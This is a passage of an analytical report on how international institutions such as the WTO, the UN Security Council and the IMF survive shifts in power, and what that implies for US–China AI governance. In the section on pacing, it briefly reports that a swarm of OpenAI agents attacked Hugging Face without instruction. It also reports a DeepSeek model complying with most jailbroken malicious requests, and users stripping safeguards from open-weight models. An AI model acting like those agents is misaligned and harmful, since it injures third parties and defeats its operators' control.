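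Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, its members, with strong American support, made rulings binding unless every member objected, and added an Appellate Body of seven judges to hear appeals. But appointing a judge requires consensus. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked all appointments from 2017. In December 2019, the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case. On 25 September 2026, the United States refused for the hundredth time to start the selection process (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

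A Korean newspaper article, 도's *이러려고 7년을 막았나*, sets out the American complaints that the judges created obligations governments had never accepted, treated their own past rulings as precedent, missed a 90-day deadline and went on hearing cases after their terms ended. Some of this is true, and other governments have admitted that the judges missed the deadline. The article also gives a less principled explanation, that rulings had limited the duties the United States could use to protect its industries.

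A country that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to a court with no judges, so the ruling never takes effect. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". In September 2020 a WTO panel found that American tariffs on China broke the rules. The United States appealed, and the tariffs stayed in place. A WTO official put the number of such appeals at 25 in September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

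Other members have built a partial substitute. Under an arbitration provision in the WTO's rules, 61 members have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals instead of blocking rulings by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The arrangement had decided two appeals by the time Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO announcement. The WTO's director-general argues that its real success is in discouraging bad appeals, which is plausible but hard to check. The substitute does not help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined.

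Governments still use the wider system. They brought 22 new disputes in two years, according to the same announcement. In November 2026, Brazil requested a panel on American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). But eleven disputes a year is less than half the 1995–2019 average of about 24. Some governments presumably see little point in winning a case if the loser can block the ruling.

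Other WTO members besides the United States can also block decisions. In March 2026 a ban on customs duties on software, films and other digital products lapsed after 28 years, because some developing countries wanted to keep the option of taxing them. By May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed to a permanent ban among themselves. In October a meeting of the WTO's General Council ended with no decision on this or on wider reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

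The staying condition helps explain why the United States has not left the WTO. It has brought 124 complaints there, more than any other member, and its exporters still benefit from other countries' tariff promises. Since it could disable the part it disliked while remaining a member, it would have given up those promises for little gain by leaving. The rest of the system still partly works. In 2025 the WTO estimated that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods took place on its basic terms, down from around 80 per cent.

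### The Security Council's permanent seats

The UN Security Council has adjusted least. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France still hold the five permanent seats created in 1945, each with a veto. The People's Republic took over China's seat from the government on Taiwan in 1971, and Russia took the Soviet one in 1991. Members added four temporary seats in 1965. But Japan, Germany and India have no permanent seat, although Japan and Germany have had larger economies than Britain and France for decades and India has more people than any other country. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent Council members, must ratify any change to the permanent seats.

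No permanent member of the Security Council has ever left the UN, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations in the 1930s. The veto is probably the main reason. A government that can block any decision against it gives up almost nothing by staying, and it may lose a good deal by being absent. In 1950 the Soviet Union could not veto the defence of South Korea because it was boycotting the Council over China's seat, and it did not repeat the boycott.

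The excluded states stay for a different reason. No other body can impose sanctions that bind every country, and India could not found one. So the Council has survived a large shift in power with hardly any reform, but its survival is weak evidence that it is useful. It could not act on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because Russia vetoed the resolution. Mearsheimer's theory fits this case better than it fits any other.

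### When the founder leaves

Since January 2025 the United States has left or announced that it will leave the World Health Organization, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the Paris climate agreement, and it has stopped taking part in the UN Human Rights Council. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 more bodies, 31 within the UN and 35 outside it, saying that they no longer served American interests (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). At the end of September the country also gave notice that it would leave a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026).

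The January order was smaller than the figure of 66 suggests. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes study groups on cotton and on lead and zinc. It also includes bodies that no country can resign from, such as the UN's own staff department for economic and social affairs. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The most important item is the UN climate convention of 1992. According to an environmental campaigner in The Independent's *Full list as Trump announces US leave 66 key international organizations*, every other country belongs to the convention, and the United States would be the first to leave.

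The IMF, the World Bank, the WTO, the IAEA and the ITU are not on the list of organizations the United States will exit. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group described the American approach as "my way or the highway" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations* (2026). GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* argues that the administration objects to institutions it cannot influence, and it can influence the IMF a great deal. In 2025, at American urging, the Fund agreed to lend $20 billion to Argentina, whose president is a Trump ally.

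The IMF also changed to keep its largest shareholder. American officials complained in 2025 that the Fund spent too much effort on climate and gender, and in October 2026 it folded the units for both into a larger department. It gave its second-highest post to the US Treasury Secretary's former chief of staff. An American has always held that post, but rarely someone so close to a serving secretary. GZERO Media reports that the Fund dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised American tariffs, although the person it chose had criticised them too. An organisation can evidently survive by meeting its founder's demands, but if this goes on for long enough, other members may doubt that it serves them too.

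The WHO is a better test of survival without the founder, because the United States had been its largest donor. The organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and lost a similar share of its staff. But in May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent and adopted a treaty on pandemics. UNESCO operated without the United States from 1984 to 2003 and again from 2018 to 2023. Both cases suggest that an organisation can survive the loss of its leading member but will do less.

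China has only partly filled the gap. Its funding of development institutions has increased tenfold since 2010, according to a Center for Global Development study reported in The Business Times (*China's funding of development institutions up sharply*). But only 11 per cent of its payments to UN bodies are voluntary, compared with over 70 per cent of American payments. Kindleberger described the 1930s in similar terms, as a time when one country no longer paid and the next was not yet willing to. Unlike in the 1930s, dozens of middle-sized countries are so far paying somewhat more.

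These withdrawals are recent, and some have not taken effect. The United States is leaving because its government dislikes these bodies, and it could easily afford to stay, so the withdrawals don't show how the bodies would fare if American power declined.

### How well do the theories do?

Hegemonic stability theory explains little after 1945 besides the end of fixed exchange rates. GATT grew as the United States' share of the world economy shrank. Intelsat renegotiated its rules and kept working, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained most of its members after the United States had lost its monopoly on reactor fuel. A defender of the theory can fairly say that the United States never declined very far, but this makes the theory hard to use, because nobody has said how far a founder must decline before its rules should fail.

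Mearsheimer's view is much better at explaining what the strongest states do. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it no longer needed Russian restraint, disabled the WTO's appeals body and kept its veto at the IMF. His view has more trouble with cases where a strong state obeyed a rule against its own interests. In December 2003, when it had no serious rival, the United States dropped its tariffs on imported steel after losing at the WTO. The European Union had been about to impose duties on some $2.2 billion of American goods, so power mattered here too. But the ruling gave the Europeans the right to retaliate and made clear to both sides how far retaliation could go, so the WTO had more influence than Mearsheimer allows.

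The best evidence for Keohane's theory is that other members have kept institutions working when the leader stopped helping. They set up the arbitration scheme at the WTO and paid more to the WHO. Suppliers of nuclear technology also replaced some lost American leverage with joint rules, though the United States did much of the organising. Keohane did not intend his theory to cover cases where members no longer share an interest. By 1936 Japan wanted a fleet that could dominate the western Pacific, and easy negotiation and good information would not have saved the naval treaty.

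Intelsat is one excellent example of Ikenberry's bargain, because the United States accepted a limit on its votes and kept a promise to renegotiate. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, it offered to give up its advantage only at the end. Ikenberry's theory has difficulty explaining the events of 2025 and 2026. It implies that a leader should value its institutions most when a rival is gaining on it, because they preserve its influence, yet the United States has been leaving or weakening many of them while China catches up. One possible reply is that Ikenberry explains what a leader stands to gain, and governments do not always act on that. If so, a government that founds an institution cannot count on its own successors to maintain it.

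The difficulty of leaving an institution explains why change is slow, but little else. It fits Britain's long departure from the European Union and the many governments that have stayed in organisations they complain about. It doesn't explain why the IMF found new work while the League of Nations, which also had a large staff and a grand headquarters, closed once its members decided to start again.

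In none of the post-war cases has a rival clearly overtaken the founder, which would be the hardest situation for an institution to survive. China's economy has been larger than America's for about a decade when adjusted for China's lower prices, but the American economy is still larger at market exchange rates, which matter more for buying influence abroad.

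## What do these precedents imply for AI?

In late 2026 the best American AI models are probably seven to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. American companies have a much larger advantage in computer chips than in models, while China may be better placed to use AI in factories. Writers on AI governance disagree about what such a short lead can achieve, and they use the same few historical cases to support quite different advice.

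### How far ahead are the models?

Most measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, and from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The UK's AI Security Institute compares models' hacking skills, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the institute's results. Some of these studies compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's computers.

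| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months (ranging from 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and the best American models (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking skills (AI Security Institute) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

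Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google have released some too, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. The Chinese lag measures how far behind one country is, while the open-weight lag measures how soon anyone, including a criminal, can run a capable model without being monitored.

The lag in months depends a good deal on the method. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at 8 points on its index and compared this with the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took more than eight months, not four. Companies release models at intervals, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but below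 Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. Its lag was therefore between five and eight months, and the margins of error on all three scores are larger than the differences between them.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, led some people to say in July that the American lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". But CAISI found that K3 was well behind at exploiting software flaws, although it used only one test, with 41 tasks. K3 is better evidence that China has caught up in some kinds of work than that it has caught up in general.

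Other errors could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. *How far behind are open models* finds that private tests, which companies cannot train for, show a gap almost twice as large as public ones do. However, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse. American companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months to Epoch's average of seven. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American labs were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

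The official American figures deserve some suspicion, because the government also promotes American AI. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 is close to Epoch's independent estimate.

### Chips and adoption

The American lead in chips is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese companies close about half of that gap by distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers.

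If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to a lead, IFP's figures imply that each adds about three and a quarter months, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. American labs could then give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. This conversion is rough, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written a year earlier, estimated that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years.

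The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened the rules in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways around the controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American export law covers chip sales but not remote use.

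These controls have one advantage over CoCom's, which covered long lists of goods from many manufacturers. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, and only ASML sells the machines to print them. Critics often object that controls push China to build its own industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. The controls seem to be slowing China for now, but it is unclear whether that is worth the hostility they cause. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the American assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will win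 everything.

Adoption is harder to measure. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best here, because it already leads in advanced manufacturing and could put slightly worse models into robots and drones sooner. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* warns that people often mistake Chinese government plans for achievements. Businesses outside China have mostly preferred closed American models, but that may be changing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the newest Chinese open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If Ding is right that countries gain most from spreading a technology widely, adoption could matter more than a few months' lead in models.

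### Widening the lead before negotiating

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies should widen their lead in models to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It gives three reasons:

- The countries that build the best models will shape the rules for using them, and Anthropic wants those countries to be democracies.
- A close race makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate.
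- A large lead would give Washington more influence over Beijing, including on AI safety.

Some evidence suggests that the leader's safety practices matter. Anthropic notes that only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

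The target looks ambitious. Even if all distillation stopped, the lead would be about 13 months by IFP's estimate, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. By the same conversion, a lead of 24 months would require about 170 times China's computing power. Anthropic also expects the lead to grow because better models will help build their successors. That may happen, but it would also make the technology harder for the leader to control.

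The nuclear case is discouraging for Anthropic's third reason. Even a complete monopoly on the bomb did not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. Anthropic could reply that its plan does not depend on China's agreement, since democracies could set standards among themselves first, as the United States and its allies did with Intelsat. But this would not restrain Chinese labs, whose models Anthropic says are less safe. (Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.)

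Qian raises a more practical problem. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer. A government that always wants a bigger lead will never reach the point where it is supposed to start negotiating. In the 1940s, confidence in a long monopoly made an agreement seem less urgent. Today's officials expect to be overtaken at any moment, which can also be a reason to put one off.

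### Using the lead to slow down

By September Amodei wanted to use some of the lead to gain time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if compliance could be checked. He did not insist on this order.

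Amodei was reacting to the growing use of AI in building new AI and to an incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He thinks an extra year or two before models become dangerously capable would greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes making parts of this plan American law. By then, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also begun keeping each new frontier model out of most AI research for 14 days, so that people could study the model before it helped build another. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still supports export controls while the United States negotiates with China.

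The size of the lead limits how much one country can slow down alone. If American companies slow down by more than their lead and Chinese companies do not slow down, China moves ahead. Three successive 90-day waits could, in the worst case, use up nine months, roughly the whole lead.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose less of its lead because Chinese companies depend on American models. If distillation saves them six months and American companies hold back their models for six months longer, the Chinese companies have older models to learn from and fall back by a similar amount. This is plausible for delayed releases, but they don't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies. Limits on computing power or automated research would, and ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a larger share of its lead under those limits, though probably not all of it.

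Other objections are political. Trump has opposed slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei says nothing about who would control the regulators, and that the rules would favour companies rich enough to help write them. His complaint is a fair warning about how to write the law, but a less convincing reason to have no law, because without one a few companies would decide for themselves how fast to go.

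### Terms that a rival could accept

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that a rival will refuse terms that lock in the other side's advantage, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. They say that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. They do not expect a broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

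The dates fit this argument fairly well. In 1968 the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so the treaty was possible once both sides had enough weapons to make war disastrous, even though their arsenals were unequal. The Baruch Plan supports the argument less, because Stalin might have refused any terms. Intelsat is a partial counterexample because European governments accepted an American majority, though they were allies and had been promised a renegotiation.

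Boudreaux's argument implies that an agreement on AI may have to wait until both countries can do each other serious harm with it. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed a substitute, which Hatz also describes. Each country would be able to sabotage the other's most important data centres, so neither would dare to rush for a decisive lead. But missiles in silos and submarines could survive a first strike, whereas nobody knows whether AI projects would recover from sabotage, or whether a government could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Because of this uncertainty, threatening sabotage might start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

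Some agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union required only a common interest, not mutual fear. Both countries, for example, wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany and South Africa. The United States and China may already share a similar interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists.

### What secrecy could buy

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the bomb. According to Hatz, Ord argues that Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos, so an AI company that kept its methods secret would still have rivals close behind. The company would therefore have little time for safety research once powerful AI was almost ready, and should start that research earlier.

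Ord's advice seems sound, but "little time" can still be a large part of a short lead. Without spies, the nuclear monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. If IFP is right, stopping distillation would extend the American lead in AI by proportionally more, from about six and a half months to thirteen. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to hinder distillation, and that Anthropic thinks this and other measures have cut the useful data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. Hiding the reasoning works less well for programming, because customers still need to see the code and the actions the model takes, and Chinese companies can learn from those.

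Secrecy also harms governance. Hatz notes Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that secrecy damages trust between countries and decisions within them. An American company that hides everything from China will find it harder to show China that it is keeping a promise to slow down.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought, whose history of Intelsat appears earlier, proposes the consortium as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The usual models are the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought thinks Intelsat is closer in one important way, because it built something mainly commercial that also mattered strategically.

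Intelsat is good evidence that a leader can share a valuable technology with its friends without immediately losing control. It offers little evidence about sharing one with a rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out of the consortium for almost all of the Cold War and founded a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AI consortium without China might help the United States keep its allies' support, but it would not change the race with China.

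The timing is also less favourable than it was for Intelsat. Nobody had a worldwide satellite network in 1964, but several private companies were already selling powerful AI by 2026. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Governments would have to buy these companies, force them to take part or compete with them. A consortium for one shared task, such as testing models, would be much cheaper, though it would lack the profits that held Intelsat together.

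### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She knows the nuclear side well, having written *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*. She accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might later help people to harm millions. But an AI model can be released for anyone to use and improve, which has never happened with a nuclear weapon.

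Other critics whom Hatz cites object to the nuclear analogy because AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and is developed by private companies. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would fail, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. She adds that it is worth knowing why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

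That is right, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, since good and bad fits both count as lessons. Her selection also favours the analogy, as she included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI. A fairer test is whether a nuclear lesson depends on something AI lacks. Four differences between the nuclear case and AI affect most of the lessons in this debate.

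**Pace.** The International Atomic Energy Agency opened three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, and the superpowers took almost four years after China's test to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even the longest AI lead that Anthropic hopes for would be shorter than either period. Negotiators can move faster on narrow subjects. In July 1963, the partial test ban talks reached agreement in under two weeks, though only after five years of failed talks. A short AI lead therefore suits small agreements better than a large organisation.

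Governments owned the bomb, so a government that signed a treaty could carry it out. AI is mostly owned by private companies, and the closest precedent is ship radio, where governments had power over Marconi's company because they licensed the coastal stations it needed. AI companies need electricity, land, chips and access to foreign markets, which gives governments similar means of control. But governments may be reluctant to use them, because they are relying on the same companies to win the AI race.

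**Ease of copying.** A bomb design was of little use without fissile material, but an AI model is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy. Once a company releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute calls the misuse of such models a "persistent and irreversible risk". Building the next frontier model, however, still takes enormous numbers of chips, which are about as hard to make as enriched uranium. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, relies on this difficulty. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and together keep chips from countries that refused to join. This could limit who builds the most powerful models, but not who uses open-weight models that have already been released.

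Large data centres are visible from space, and inspectors could count the chips inside them, but they could not so easily see what the chips are doing. Arms controllers had a similar problem with SALT I, which counted missile launchers but not warheads. A limit on computing power would leave companies free to improve their methods, and a 90-day wait before using a new model for research would be impossible to verify from outside. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check the wait, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's experts work inside its leading labs. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety, also in Hatz's review, found that countries could share complicated safety technology only when they trusted each other a good deal, because sharing it risked exposing their secrets.

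IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification methods now. This seems sensible even if no agreement is near. In the 1940s, American and Soviet negotiators argued about inspection before anyone knew how to do it. The test ban was possible partly because each country could already detect the other's explosions.

### AI institutions at the end of 2026

Governments have set up several international bodies for AI since 2023, but most of them can only discuss, study or advise.

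| Body or agreement | Began | Members | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature in September 2024 | Signatories in Europe and beyond, including the United States | Requires parties to protect human rights when governments use AI; leaves out national defence |
| International network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Compares methods of testing models |
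| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; the dialogue is open to all UN members | Reports on research and hosts discussion |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | United States and China | Discusses risks and plans a channel for reporting incidents |

The European Union's AI Act binds companies, including American ones that sell there, but it is the law of one bloc. In September 2026 the White House and leading American companies agreed on a voluntary accord that supports something like Amodei's embedded evaluators.

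The US–China dialogue matters most for the race between the two countries. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it at their September summit. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An earlier official dialogue met in Geneva in May 2024 and led to no regular talks, but in November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

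US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the new AI dialogue between the US and China had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were still setting up the channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the original announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose.

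The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a close precedent for an AI incident channel. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. The United States then had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the hotline outlasted that lead by decades. It cost little and gave neither side an advantage, so neither had a reason to close it. An AI incident channel could last for the same reasons, but it would not limit what either country builds. Using it would also require a government to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model, which is more embarrassing than using the hotline.

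China wants the United Nations to have the central role. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September while welcoming the American talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, and a year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States, by contrast, was one of two countries to vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

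These positions match each country's place in the race. China is behind in models and chips but has many supporters in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. The United States is ahead and prefers bilateral talks or rules made with its allies. Most other countries have no frontier AI company and would have little say in an agreement between the United States and China. They may therefore support the UN, even if they distrust China.
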